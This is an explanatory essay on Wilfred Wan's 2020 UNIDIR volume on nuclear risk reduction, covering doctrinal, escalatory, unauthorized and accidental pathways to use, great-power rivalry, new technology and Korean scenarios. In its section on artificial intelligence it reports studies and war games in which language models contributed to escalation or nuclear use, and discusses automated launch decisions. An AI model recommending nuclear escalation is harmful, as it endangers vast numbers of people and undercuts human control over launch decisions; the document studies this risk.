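# Wilfred Wan's "Nuclear Risk Reduction: Closing Pathways to Use" (UNIDIR, 2020)

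## What is the report, and why was it written?

*Nuclear Risk Reduction: Closing Pathways to Use* is a collection of nine chapters on how a state or an armed group might come to use a nuclear weapon, and on what governments could do to make that less likely. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) released it in Geneva on 20 April 2020. Wilfred Wan, a political scientist on the institute's staff, edited the volume and wrote the introduction, the analytical framework and the conclusion. Six other specialists wrote the rest. In the report, "nuclear risk" means only the risk that someone uses a nuclear weapon, deliberately or not. Risk reduction means anything that lowers that risk, whether or not the number of weapons falls.

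Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five of them as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Diplomats call these five the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council. Liddle (2019), then the British disarmament ambassador, points out in *Disarmament blog* that the two roles are not directly linked. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's parties meet periodically in review conferences. UNIDIR intended the volume to be useful at the one due in spring 2020, but the conference was postponed before the volume came out.

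UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the UN, funded by voluntary contributions from governments and foundations. It does research and brings governments and researchers together, but it does not negotiate and has no power over any state's weapons. Wan worked in its programme on weapons of mass destruction and other strategic weapons. He had published a book on regional approaches to non-proliferation in 2018, and the structure of the volume reflects an interest in regions.

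### How the volume was made

Between Wan's opening and closing chapters stand two on worldwide conditions and four on regions.

| Chapter | Author and post in 2020 | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ankit Panda, Federation of American Scientists | Rivalry among the United States, Russia and China |
| 4 | John Borrie, UNIDIR | New military technology |
| 5 | Ulrich Kühn, University of Hamburg | The Euro-Atlantic |
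| 6 | Tanya Ogilvie-White, Australian National University | Northeast Asia, chiefly the Korean Peninsula |
| 7 | Manpreet Sethi, Centre for Air Power Studies, New Delhi | Southern Asia |
| 8 | Hassan Elbahtimy, King's College London | The Middle East |

The report's two worldwide subjects are great-power rivalry and technology. Wan explains that they were chosen because he regards them as causes of other trends that also affect nuclear risk, such as the decay of arms control treaties.

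UNIDIR invited the authors as experts on their subjects, asked them to use the terms of its earlier papers, and gave them a series of thematic questions. Each author was to examine the doctrines and capabilities of the nuclear-armed states concerned, their relations with one another and with the allies they protect, and the general security of the region. The author would use this to draw up a "risk profile", then look for measures that states could take, both together and alone. The six authors met Wan and five other specialists for a two-day workshop in November 2019. The chapters then went through double-blind review, in which author and reviewer do not know each other's names. In the acknowledgements, Wan thanks nine outside reviewers, including Nina Tannenwald, known for her work on the taboo against nuclear use, and Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy.

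This procedure makes the chapters easier to compare than those of most edited books. But where the chapters agree, their agreement is not quite independent, because the authors started from one vocabulary and discussed their themes together as they worked.

Australia, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland paid for the research. None of them has nuclear weapons, and all but Australia belonged to a diplomatic group that was promoting risk reduction. A disclaimer attributes the views to the individual authors alone, not to the UN, UNIDIR or the sponsors. The recommendations are therefore expert advice from inside a UN institute, and no government had agreed to them.

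### The earlier UNIDIR studies

The volume came at the end of three years of work. In April 2017 UNIDIR published *Understanding Nuclear Weapon Risks* (Borrie, Caughley and Wan, 2017), a collection with chapters on false alarms, cyberattack, nuclear-armed cruise missiles and terrorism, among other subjects. Diplomats had spent several years on the humanitarian consequences of a nuclear explosion, and Borrie and colleagues say the 2017 study added attention to the probability of one. The same three editors summarised the study for an American arms control journal in *Trends in Nuclear Risks* (2017). One of its conclusions was that risk is intrinsic to nuclear deterrence, because deterrence works partly by making an adversary uncertain. If this is right, a state that relies on deterrence will want to keep some of the risk that others ask it to remove.

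The second study, *Nuclear Risk Reduction: The State of Ideas* (Wan, 2019), was a short paper for a side event at the 2019 preparatory meeting for the NPT review conference. It collected existing proposals and sorted them into 22 kinds of activity under four headings: doctrine, strategy, operations and transparency. The proposals ranged from pledges of no first use (a promise to use nuclear weapons only after a nuclear attack) to barriers on missile silos. Wan found many ideas but few systematic attempts to work out which of them would work where. The catalogue was also limited because measures under different headings depend on each other. For example, a switch that delays a missile launch is an operational measure, but no state would install one without also considering its strategy and doctrine.

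Wan organised the subject by the routes that lead to nuclear use. He took the idea from Joseph Nye, the American political scientist, who had argued in 1984 that efforts to prevent a nuclear war should start from the likely ways one might begin. Wan developed this approach in *Nuclear Risk Reduction: A Framework for Analysis*, which UNIDIR released on 27 June 2019. The paper built on Nye's idea by identifying four pathways to nuclear use (doctrinal, escalatory, unauthorized and accidental) and matching each with measures against it. The 2020 volume reprints the paper as chapter 2, and chapters 3 to 8 apply its framework.

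### A phrase on many agendas

By then risk reduction had become a common theme in disarmament diplomacy. A UN working group had discussed it in 2016 and the UN Disarmament Commission in 2018. On 24 May 2018 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, launched *An Agenda for Disarmament*, which puts the world's stock at approximately 15,000 nuclear weapons, hundreds of them ready for launch within minutes. In one of its action points, he asked the UN's disarmament office and UNIDIR to back the "urgent pursuit and implementation" of steps that make nuclear use less likely. *Other developments related to multilateral treaties and initiatives on nuclear arms control*, a survey by Erästö, Kile and colleagues in the 2019 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reprints the action point. Renata Dwan, then UNIDIR's director, repeats the quoted phrase in her foreword to the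 2020 report. UNIDIR therefore had a task from the Secretary-General as well as a research interest in the subject.

Governments were meanwhile pursuing the subject in at least four groupings, and they did not mean the same thing by it.

The P5 had met since 2009, when Britain first convened them. Their annual conference lapsed after 2016 and resumed in Beijing in January 2019. Liddle, who reported on the meeting, says the states discussed their doctrines in depth so that each would understand how and when the others might use their weapons. The five met again in London in February 2020, two months before the volume appeared. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China Advocates Cooperation Among the Five Nuclear-Weapon States to Maintain the Treaty* (2020), they agreed to continue exchanges on nuclear policy and on reducing strategic risks. Beijing was evidently willing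 to discuss risk but not limits on weapons. Fu Cong, who led the Chinese delegation in London, rejected three-way arms control talks with the United States and Russia, whose arsenals are each about ten times the size of China's.

Three of the P5 also belong to the Group of Seven. The G7 (2019) statement on non-proliferation and disarmament, issued that April, has a paragraph on "strategic risk reduction" that lists dialogue on doctrines, contacts between armed forces, hotlines and advance notice of missile launches. The statement covers stockpile reductions separately.

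Sweden's Stockholm Initiative linked risk reduction to disarmament. Ministers from 16 states without nuclear weapons, including several American allies, launched it on 11 June 2019. Their declaration, the Government of Sweden's *The Stockholm Ministerial Meeting on Nuclear Disarmament and the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2019), mentions reducing the risks of use alongside a smaller role for nuclear weapons in doctrine and stronger promises not to attack states that have none. The ministers called such measures "stepping stones" towards the disarmament that Article VI of the NPT requires. They adopted concrete proposals in Berlin on 25 February 2020, according to the Government of Sweden's *Stockholm Initiative for Nuclear Disarmament*.

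In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued instead that states should first deal with the security concerns that lead them to keep nuclear weapons. The New Agenda Coalition (Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) rejected this, replying that carrying out existing disarmament commitments would itself improve the security environment (quoted in Erästö and colleagues). The United States went ahead with its initiative, Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament. At the first plenary meeting, on 2 July 2019, Ford set out three topics on behalf of the State Department, the third of which was interim measures to address nuclear risks and make war between nuclear-armed states less likely (Ford 2019, *Inaugurating a New and More Realistic Global Disarmament Dialogue*). Some participants came from states outside the NPT, and Ford said the process should not centre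 on the treaty.

The Stockholm ministers saw risk reduction as a step in carrying out a promise to disarm, whereas the United States saw it as something useful to do while the conditions for disarmament were missing. The P5 and the G7 could pursue much of it without choosing between these views.

Wan also responds to two objections to risk reduction. Some argue that it protects the status quo, and they can point to nuclear-armed states that describe the modernisation of their arsenals as an improvement in safety. Wan replies that risk reduction is a distinct task which can make disarmament talks easier, and he grants that modernisation may prevent accidents while making weapons more usable in war. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais has called a permanently high risk of nuclear use a myth, since no one has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. Wan accepts that good management rather than luck may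 explain this record, but says the management will have to change as the technology does. This second reply is a reasonable case for precaution, though it leaves open how high the risk is.

### Why agreement had not become policy

Wan's introduction describes several obstacles to turning the general wish to reduce risk into actual measures. One is the P5's narrow agenda. In their January 2019 statement, they refer to risks arising from "misunderstandings and misjudgments". But a government can deliberately use a nuclear weapon on a battlefield without any misunderstanding, and a technical fault can cause an accident between states that understand each other well. Talks on doctrine do little about either case. Wan finds the same emphasis in the G7 statement, but he slightly overstates it, because the G7 list also includes "accident measure" agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union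 made an agreement of that type in 1971, promising among other things to notify each other of possible detonation incidents.

A deeper obstacle is that states disagree about what is dangerous, which Wan attributes to their different constituencies, priorities and strategic cultures. This disagreement has stalled proposals for no first use and for de-alerting (changing how weapons are deployed so that launching them takes longer). Supporters think these steps would reduce the occasions for using nuclear weapons and give leaders more time to think, while opponents believe they would make war more likely by weakening deterrence or upsetting the strategic balance. Both sides are talking about reducing risk, and a better definition of the term would not resolve their disagreement.

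Deciding which states should take part is also difficult. Talks among the P5 leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states, including India and Pakistan. The American initiative brought in India, Israel and Pakistan, but other governments may feel that including them legitimises nuclear arsenals outside the NPT. Wan also sees practical problems with larger forums, where states may say less in front of those they regard as outsiders, and meetings can turn into echo chambers or places to air grievances.

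Finally, the risk keeps changing. Wan expected artificial intelligence to take a larger part in early warning and in command and control. He also expected the satellites that nuclear forces depend on to share outer space with a growing number of other systems, and new long-range missiles to be able to carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. Such developments make systems more complex and can leave leaders less time to decide. Even if two governments agree on an assessment of the risk, it may be out of date before they act on it.

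Wan's approach is to move from general principles to the specific ways nuclear weapons could come to be used in specific regions. Two governments that will never agree about deterrence might still agree to announce their missile tests. This approach is better suited to dealing with the disagreement over what is dangerous than to broadening the P5's narrow agenda, because those five governments chose that agenda themselves and outside analysis gives them no strong reason to widen it. Wan also concedes that closer study of what each state wants "may only reveal unbridgeable gaps".

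## How could nuclear weapons come to be used, and what would prevent it?

Wan argues in the framework chapter of the UNIDIR volume that an important case does not fit the common division of nuclear use into intentional and inadvertent. If a warning system falsely reports an attack and a leader orders a launch in response, the leader means to fire but would not have done so without the error. Some writers add a third category for everything else, but that does not settle where this case belongs. In 2018 Van der Meer, of the Dutch institute Clingendael, sorted use into unauthorized, unintended, and intended but based on incorrect assumptions. The false alarm fits the last category, but the scheme has no place for a leader who understands the situation correctly and fires anyway.

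Wan identifies four pathways to nuclear use, grouped by cause. Doctrinal use follows a state's declared policy, including whatever the policy leaves vague. Escalatory use grows out of a crisis or war already under way. Unauthorized use happens without the state's approval, either by its own personnel or by an armed group with a stolen or home-made device. Accidental use results from technical or human error, and Wan includes false alarms in this category. For each pathway, he sets objectives for reducing the risk and collects measures others have proposed.

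| Pathway | Objectives | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrinal | Stigmatise use; narrow the conditions for it; clarify doctrine | No-first-use pledges; ruling out a nuclear reply to a cyberattack; talks on nuclear policy |
| Escalatory | Increase predictability; strengthen restraint; prevent crises | A shared vocabulary for deterrence; de-alerting; advance notice of missile tests |
| Unauthorized | Improve safeguarding; improve risk assessment | A worldwide system for tracking weapons-usable material; independent oversight of each arsenal |
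| Accidental | Strengthen safety features; enhance operator control; contain the consequences of errors | Coded locks on weapons; a two-person rule; joint monitoring of missile launches |

Wan says he does not analyse the pros and cons of these measures or their unintended consequences, and he gives no probabilities. A government can use the framework to identify sources of danger, but not to judge whether an accident is more likely than a battlefield strike or whether a particular measure's benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

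### Doctrinal use

Most nuclear-armed states have said something about when they would use their weapons. China and India have pledged no first use, though in 2003 India kept the option of nuclear retaliation for a major biological or chemical attack. Other states have less restrictive policies. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review reserved nuclear use for extreme circumstances but said the weapons also help deter "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". It did not define these attacks but listed possible targets, including civilian infrastructure and nuclear command systems, and some readers concluded that a cyberattack might prompt a nuclear response. Russia's 2014 Military Doctrine allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression "when the very existence of the state is in jeopardy".

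A few people would have to decide whether events fit these phrases, perhaps before the attack they expected had arrived. Wan worries that an adversary, who can only guess how they would decide, might cross a threshold without knowing where it was.

Both governments have since restated their policies. The US Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* says that nuclear weapons must also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks". Pentagon officials confirmed in August 2026 that declared policy would stay unchanged, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Russia has widened its conditions for nuclear use. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that creates a "critical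 threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The Polish Institute of International Affairs' *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* describes this as a lower declared threshold, but not as a sign of greater danger in the war then under way in Ukraine.

The easiest measure against doctrinal use is a political statement. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", and Wan lists proposals to reaffirm that declaration. The P5 jointly reaffirmed it in January 2022, as the Congressional Research Service's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* records. This may have strengthened the taboo a little, but it left open when each of them would use a nuclear weapon. Later that year the United States again declined to promise no first use, and in 2024 Russia lowered its threshold for nuclear use. The statement may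 also fail to deter a leader who is considering one small strike and doubts that it would start a nuclear war.

Narrowing the conditions for use requires more of a government. One option is a "sole purpose" policy, under which nuclear weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. In 2022, the Defense Department concluded that both sole purpose and no first use carried an unacceptable risk. It argued that rivals were fielding non-nuclear weapons capable of strategic-level damage, and that some allies were especially exposed to them. It kept sole purpose as a long-term goal.

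Deterrence theory gives states a reason not to clarify their nuclear doctrine. Thomas Schelling, the American economist who helped found the theory, pointed out that a threat can work even if nobody would deliberately carry it out, because events may slip out of both sides' control. A state that publishes its exact threshold for nuclear use loses some of this effect and tells its adversary how far it can safely go. Russia's principles of deterrence include keeping an adversary uncertain about the scale, time and place of nuclear use. The United States also wants its policy to complicate an adversary's calculations.

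Wan replies that the case for ambiguity depends on mutual restraint, which is harder to count on when more states have nuclear weapons and understand deterrence differently. His reply is stronger against some ambiguities than others. Nobody gains if a state attacks a satellite without knowing that its owner regards it as part of the nuclear force. But uncertainty about how large an invasion would provoke a nuclear response may deter invasion. A government could make clear which satellites it considers part of its nuclear force and still be vague about how it would respond to an invasion.

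### Escalatory use

A state may use nuclear weapons because a conventional war is going badly, or because it fears that an attack will destroy them. Wan adds that nuclear and conventional forces are becoming harder to tell apart. Some missiles can carry either kind of warhead and some satellites serve both kinds of force, so a strike meant for conventional forces can look like a strike on nuclear ones.

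His historical case is the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, which began when the United States discovered Soviet ballistic missiles on the island. The US Navy detonated depth charges and hand grenades to signal Soviet submarines to surface. The Americans did not know that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes, and the crews sometimes mistook the signal for an attack. One captain told an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo for battle. By some accounts, he could not reach the General Staff and decided against firing only after consulting his officers, among them the brigade's chief of staff.

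Some of Wan's measures apply directly to this case. With agreed signals, the captain would have known what the explosions meant, and in 1972 the American and Soviet governments made an agreement on incidents at sea that covered such signals. The Americans might have been more careful if the two sides had exchanged information about their weapons. The Moscow–Washington hotline, set up in response to the crisis, would not have helped a captain who could not reach his own headquarters.

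De-alerting is much more disputed. Proposals include storing warheads apart from missiles, removing guidance systems, and fitting safety switches or visible barriers to silos. The most ambitious proposals would lengthen the time needed to launch from minutes to days or weeks, so that leaders could check a warning before acting on it.

The Defense Department argued in the *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* that further de-alerting of land-based missiles could make a crisis less stable, because an adversary would have more reason to attack missiles that could not fire soon, or could raise the readiness of its own forces to apply pressure. But the department wrote that American forces can absorb a first attack, and that in the most plausible scenarios the president would have time to deliberate. If so, a delay in launching land-based missiles would harm the United States less than the first objection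 implies, because other forces could still retaliate. The delay would also help less, because the president would already have time. The stronger objection is that de-alerting could lead to a race to put forces back on alert.

The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that the US requirement to be able to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces before they launch gives Russia and China a reason to fire sooner in a crisis. The same requirement would also give them a reason to refuse de-alerting.

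Wan's measures for restraint also include withdrawing or dismantling battlefield nuclear weapons. American policy is moving in the opposite direction, since a Pentagon review under way in 2026 is expected to recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026), Admiral Richard Correll, who commands US strategic forces, says such options would make adversaries less willing to consider a regional nuclear strike. The association, which campaigns for arms control, believes they would make nuclear war more likely. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a limited nuclear war, so there is no precedent showing whether one would stay limited.

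Rivals have found it easier to agree on preventing crises than on giving up weapons or changing when they would use them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1989 to prevent dangerous military activities. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests. None of these agreements required a state to give up a weapon or change when it would use one, which probably helps explain why governments accepted them.

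### Unauthorized use

In August 1991 eight members of the Soviet government declared a state of emergency and seized power from Gorbachev for about 72 hours. According to Wan, Gorbachev lost contact with the outside world, including officers on his nuclear watch. Loyal military officials allegedly disabled his nuclear briefcase, part of the system for authorising a launch. The defence minister and the chief of the General Staff also had briefcases, which reportedly stopped working once Gorbachev's had disappeared. A retired colonel of the Soviet missile forces later said that battlefield nuclear weapons had fewer safeguards against misuse than strategic ones.

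The coup also shows why an unauthorized launch is hard to define. A launch is unauthorized only if someone else has the authority to order it, and for three days it was unclear who had that authority. Technical locks can stop a person without the codes, but they don't determine which of two rival governments should have the codes.

Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, most discussion has focused on armed groups. Al-Qaida had tried for nearly a decade to obtain nuclear weapons. Islamic State acquired about 40 kg of uranium from scientific institutions in Iraq, but it was low-enriched and so not usable in a nuclear weapon. Wan acknowledges that experts find a "dirty bomb" more plausible. Such a device scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it would not count as nuclear use as the volume defines it.

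Wan's first objective is to deny access to weapons and materials by protecting them better wherever they are stored or moved. Through its Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, the United States gave former Soviet states money and technical help to secure warheads and materials. It has reportedly helped Pakistan protect its stockpile too. These measures do little to weaken deterrence, since no government wants to lose a warhead. But American and Russian cooperation on securing stockpiles and materials had stopped by the time Wan wrote.

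The second objective, better assessment, conflicts with secrecy. About 83 per cent of the world's highly enriched uranium and plutonium is in non-civilian custody, and the public knows little about how states guard it. Wan proposes independent oversight within each country and exchanges of intelligence about incidents. One model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's database, to which governments voluntarily report trafficking and other incidents involving nuclear material. He accepts that states have good reasons not to reveal their weak points. Independent inspectors inside a government are therefore more realistic than full disclosure to rivals, though they too would increase the number of people who know the secrets.

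### Accidental use

In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and within seconds it reported four more. The system rated the signals highly reliable. Lieutenant-Colonel Stanislav Petrov had no time to run a check, so he relied on instinct and reported the alarm as false. A satellite's sensors had given false readings because of sunlight reflecting off high clouds. According to Wan, a simulated Soviet attack had entered the live warning system at the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) four years earlier. The report reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who learned it was false before he called the president.

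Wan draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why such events recur. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that the parts of some technologies interact in ways the designers did not foresee, and are so tightly coupled that one failure spreads before anyone can step in. Careful management can make serious accidents in such systems rarer but cannot rule them out. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied this theory to American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and found that during the 1962 crisis they could have failed in many ways that nobody had anticipated.

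This theory creates a problem for Wan's first objective, because each new safety feature is another part that can interact with the rest. At NORAD, a simulated attack produced a false report of a real attack. Shock-resistant explosives and fire-resistant weapon cores carry less of this risk because they work without instructions from a computer. The United States also uses permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. Wan reports that cost and bureaucratic resistance have delayed such improvements.

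Some states require two authorised people to be present for every critical operation, to reduce mistakes by operators. The United States also checks a warning of attack with two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radar, because a reflection that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. But radar can detect a distant missile only after it has risen above the horizon, so waiting for the second check leaves leaders less time to decide.

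Petrov's decision seems to support keeping people in control, but people also make errors under pressure. Wan concedes that giving operators more control and protecting the system from them both carry risks. Some analysts expect machine learning could help by sorting warning data faster, though it would also make the system more complex in ways operators cannot inspect.

The third objective assumes that errors will happen anyway. In 1998 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a centre where their officers would monitor missile launches together. They signed a detailed memorandum in 2000 and reaffirmed their support several times, but never carried out the plan. Such a centre could help in cases like the one in 1995, when the Russian military mistook a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible incoming missile.

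### How one crisis opened all four pathways

Wan says that his categories are not "hard and fast", and a false alarm could fall into two of them. Under the Russian Foreign Ministry's 2024 text, "reliable data" on a ballistic missile attack is one of the conditions that permit nuclear use. If Russian leaders launched on false data that they believed to be reliable, the use would be accidental because of the error that caused it, but also doctrinal because they would be following stated policy. The false alarm, which did not fit the older division, therefore does not fit neatly into Wan's either. This overlap matters less for reducing risk than it would for assigning blame, because a government can work on both its sensors and its launch policy.

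The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is Wan's fullest example of how pathways to nuclear use can interact. President John F. Kennedy promised a "full retaliatory response" against the Soviet Union if Cuba launched a nuclear missile at any country in the Western Hemisphere, which widened the circumstances for doctrinal use. Raising the alert level put more strain on warning and response systems and made accidents more likely. An encounter with a Soviet submarine nearly led to escalatory use. Firing its nuclear torpedo might also have been an unauthorized launch, since historians still dispute whether the captain needed an order from Moscow.

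These dangers shared some causes. Leaders were under pressure to look firm, they had little time, and their forces were more ready to fire than usual. All four risks therefore rise together in a crisis, so an analyst who estimated them separately in peacetime and added them up could badly underestimate the danger. The shared causes also strengthen the case for measures that give leaders more time, since such measures affect several pathways at once.

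Other measures may close one pathway while widening another. Strict central control makes an unauthorized launch harder, but it gives a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike a reason to grant commanders launch authority in advance. Wan notes that Britain and Russia have procedures for doing this under strict conditions. Advance authority makes retaliation more certain, but it leaves the launch decision with people who may be cut off from their government, as the submarine captain was in 1962.

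## How do rivalry, new technology and regional conflict change the risk?

Wan's four pathways exist wherever there are nuclear weapons. The other six authors of the UNIDIR volume examine what was widening them in 2020.

### Rivalry among the United States, Russia and China

Ankit Panda argues that the United States, Russia and China each plan for the worst the others might do. Many American officials believe that Russia would use a few nuclear weapons early in a war to make NATO back down, a strategy known as "escalate to de-escalate". Russian officials deny having such a strategy. Russia and China fear that an American first strike would destroy most of their missiles and that American defences would stop the rest.

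In 2002 the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, then built defences that it said were aimed only at small arsenals such as North Korea's. China responded by fitting missiles with several warheads each and building more mobile launchers. Russia developed new weapons to get past the defences, including Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with supposedly unlimited range. These weapons in turn increased American interest in better defences, though each government could call its own step defensive. The competition also led to an accident in August 2019, when a Burevestnik exploded during a recovery operation and killed several scientists.

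Panda suggests that the United States accept limits on missile defence in return for Russian and Chinese limits on new delivery systems, but he thinks relations would have to change fundamentally first. A narrower problem looks easier to solve. If the United States fired interceptors at a North Korean missile, Russian warning systems might misidentify them as American missiles heading for Russia. The two governments could discuss how to prevent this without agreeing on any limits.

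### How technology can unsettle deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is most stable when each side is confident that enough of its weapons would survive an attack to strike back. John Borrie identifies four ways in which new technology can disturb it:

- States can build missile defences, or find ways to disable an adversary's missiles and satellites, for example by cyberattack before launch.
- Non-nuclear weapons can take over tasks once reserved for nuclear ones, such as destroying nuclear forces or their command, control and communications (C3), the systems through which leaders direct them.
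- Better sensors, drones and machine learning can help to find weapons that depend on hiding.
- Precise nuclear weapons with a lower explosive yield can make a nuclear threat more believable, and arguably make the weapons more usable.

The effects of tracking, striking and intercepting missiles multiply. Suppose a state has 100 missiles, and an adversary destroys 90 of them on the ground and intercepts half of the rest. Five get through. If better tracking allows the adversary to destroy 96 on the ground, only two get through. These invented numbers show why a modest missile defence is a greater threat to China than to Russia, which has a much larger arsenal. Borrie argues that military planners cannot rule out such an attack, even if it is unlikely, so they ask for new weapons or wider conditions for nuclear use.

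One of Borrie's examples is the hypersonic glide vehicle, which a rocket lifts and releases. It then glides to its target at more than five times the speed of sound, manoeuvring on the way. Borrie thinks some of the alarm about these weapons is hype, since intercontinental missiles arrive just as fast and existing defences cannot stop them either. He worries more about a crisis in which the state under attack may not know whether the glider has a nuclear warhead or where it will land, and has little time to find out. That state might conclude that a conventional strike is aimed at its nuclear forces. A state that cannot afford gliders could respond by putting its nuclear forces on higher alert, which is cheaper but would make a mistake more likely.

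Satellites present a similar problem because of the overlap between nuclear and conventional forces that Wan describes, which strategists call entanglement. By 2020 the United States, China and India had each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test. Borrie expects both sides in a conventional war between major powers to attack satellites to blind the other's army and navy, even though nuclear forces depend on some of the same satellites.

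An adversary may misread the size of an attack that uses lower-yield weapons. In 2020 the United States had just deployed a warhead of about five kilotons on submarines whose other missiles carry warheads of 90 or 455 kilotons. An adversary that detected a launch could not tell which kind of warhead the missile carried.

### Artificial intelligence in nuclear systems

When Borrie wrote, it was unclear how far governments were using artificial intelligence (AI) in their nuclear forces, but he found it implausible that they would keep it out. AI could interpret early-warning data, help leaders decide what to do and search for an adversary's mobile launchers. Uncrewed aircraft and submarines might eventually carry nuclear weapons. Borrie also quotes a 2018 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, on how an AI with no connection to nuclear launchers could still advise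 people on escalation.

Wan worries most that an adversary could hack such a system or feed it false data. Because these systems adjust themselves to improve their performance, people often cannot inspect how they reach a result and so cannot rule out interference. If a government discovered tampering during a crisis, it might lose confidence in its nuclear forces as a whole, and its leaders could feel pressure to launch while they still could, a situation strategists call "use it or lose it". If the government failed to discover the tampering, it might escalate because of false information. Even a sound system could cause trouble if rivals did not know how much a launch decision depended on it.

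Losing confidence in a system does not automatically lead to a launch. A government can switch off the suspect system and rely on other sources, and if it has submarines at sea, it knows that some of its weapons will survive. The pressure to launch would be greatest on a state with few weapons, all of them vulnerable, and no independent way to check a warning.

Later research supports Borrie's expectation that AI would enter nuclear systems through handling information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2022 US Defense Department strategy for connecting all US forces. AI is central to the part that makes sense of incoming data, and one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear C3. This is evidence of a plan to link nuclear C3 with the systems connecting US forces, but not evidence that AI advises anyone on a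 nuclear launch.

Wan returned to the subject at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three areas where AI is or could be used: warning of an attack, targeting, and support for decisions. Faster analysis of warning data could give leaders more time. But a warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack, and tuning it to reduce one error generally increases the other. Even a very low rate of false alarms matters when real attacks almost never happen. A system that checked for an attack every minute and raised a false alarm once in a million checks would raise one about every two years.

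AI could also lead states to rely more on these warnings. According to Su and colleagues, a state that fears its missiles would not survive an attack may adopt a policy of launching on warning, before the incoming weapons land. It would then have less chance to discover that an alarm was false.

Training such systems is difficult because there have been few nuclear crises to learn from. Su and colleagues say that this shortage leads developers to rely on large language models, which learn from general text. They cite several studies and war games in which language models contributed to escalation or nuclear use. One study is from 2024, when models were far less capable, so its results may not hold for current models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests frontier models in escalation and arms control scenarios. Even a good test measures only what a model would recommend, while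 the risk also depends on whether officials would follow the recommendation.

AI can raise nuclear risk without being part of a nuclear system, according to *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (SIPRI, 2025). Software that advises conventional forces may speed up a war and bias commanders towards acting, for reasons they cannot examine. A state might also use AI in a cyberattack on a satellite that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the satellite's owner might respond as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack. A promise that only people will order a nuclear launch would not prevent either of these outcomes.

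Some governments may not want to make that promise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. States have a similar motive for giving commanders launch authority in advance. The paper acknowledges that AI might make more rational decisions than people do, but nobody can test that against real nuclear wars.

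### Borrie's three steps

Borrie proposes that states first try to understand how the new technologies affect stability. Retired senior officials from rival states could sit on joint advisory boards, serving officers could meet more often, and an international conference could bring in states outside the P5. He wants governments to discuss AI in particular, so that they use it to allow more time for decisions in a crisis.

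The next step is to clarify or restrict behaviour. States could declare whether each hypersonic weapon is nuclear or conventional and allow inspections to confirm it. They could promise not to be the first to use such weapons against another state's nuclear C3. In space, they could give notice before moving a craft close to someone else's satellite, and test anti-satellite weapons without leaving long-lived debris. Borrie says that others would quickly notice a broken promise about hypersonic weapons. That may discourage cheating, but they would notice only after the attack had happened.

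Finally, states could restrict the weapons themselves. Borrie's priorities were to extend New START, the 2010 treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and to limit or ban nuclear-armed cruise missiles, which are easy to confuse with conventional ones. States without these missiles could begin by agreeing not to acquire them.

Borrie expects the steps to overlap, and political statements to be more achievable than treaties in the short run. AI appears only in the first step. He proposes no rule of conduct or limit for it, perhaps because inspectors cannot check a rival's software as easily as they can count its missiles.

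### Four Korean scenarios

Tanya Ogilvie-White works through all four pathways for a single place, the Korean Peninsula, with a hypothetical chain of events for each.

In her doctrinal scenario, the United States learns that North Korea will soon have nuclear weapons able to survive a first strike. It attacks with nuclear weapons before that happens, and North Korea retaliates from hidden sites. She therefore sees American policy as the larger doctrinal danger, although she considers the scenario relatively unlikely. In June 1994 President Bill Clinton reportedly came close to ordering an attack on the Yongbyon reactor, despite estimates that up to a million people could die. Barack Obama is said to have considered a disarming strike in 2016. She does not say that either president meant to use nuclear weapons. She recommends that the United States rule out using them in a disarming strike.

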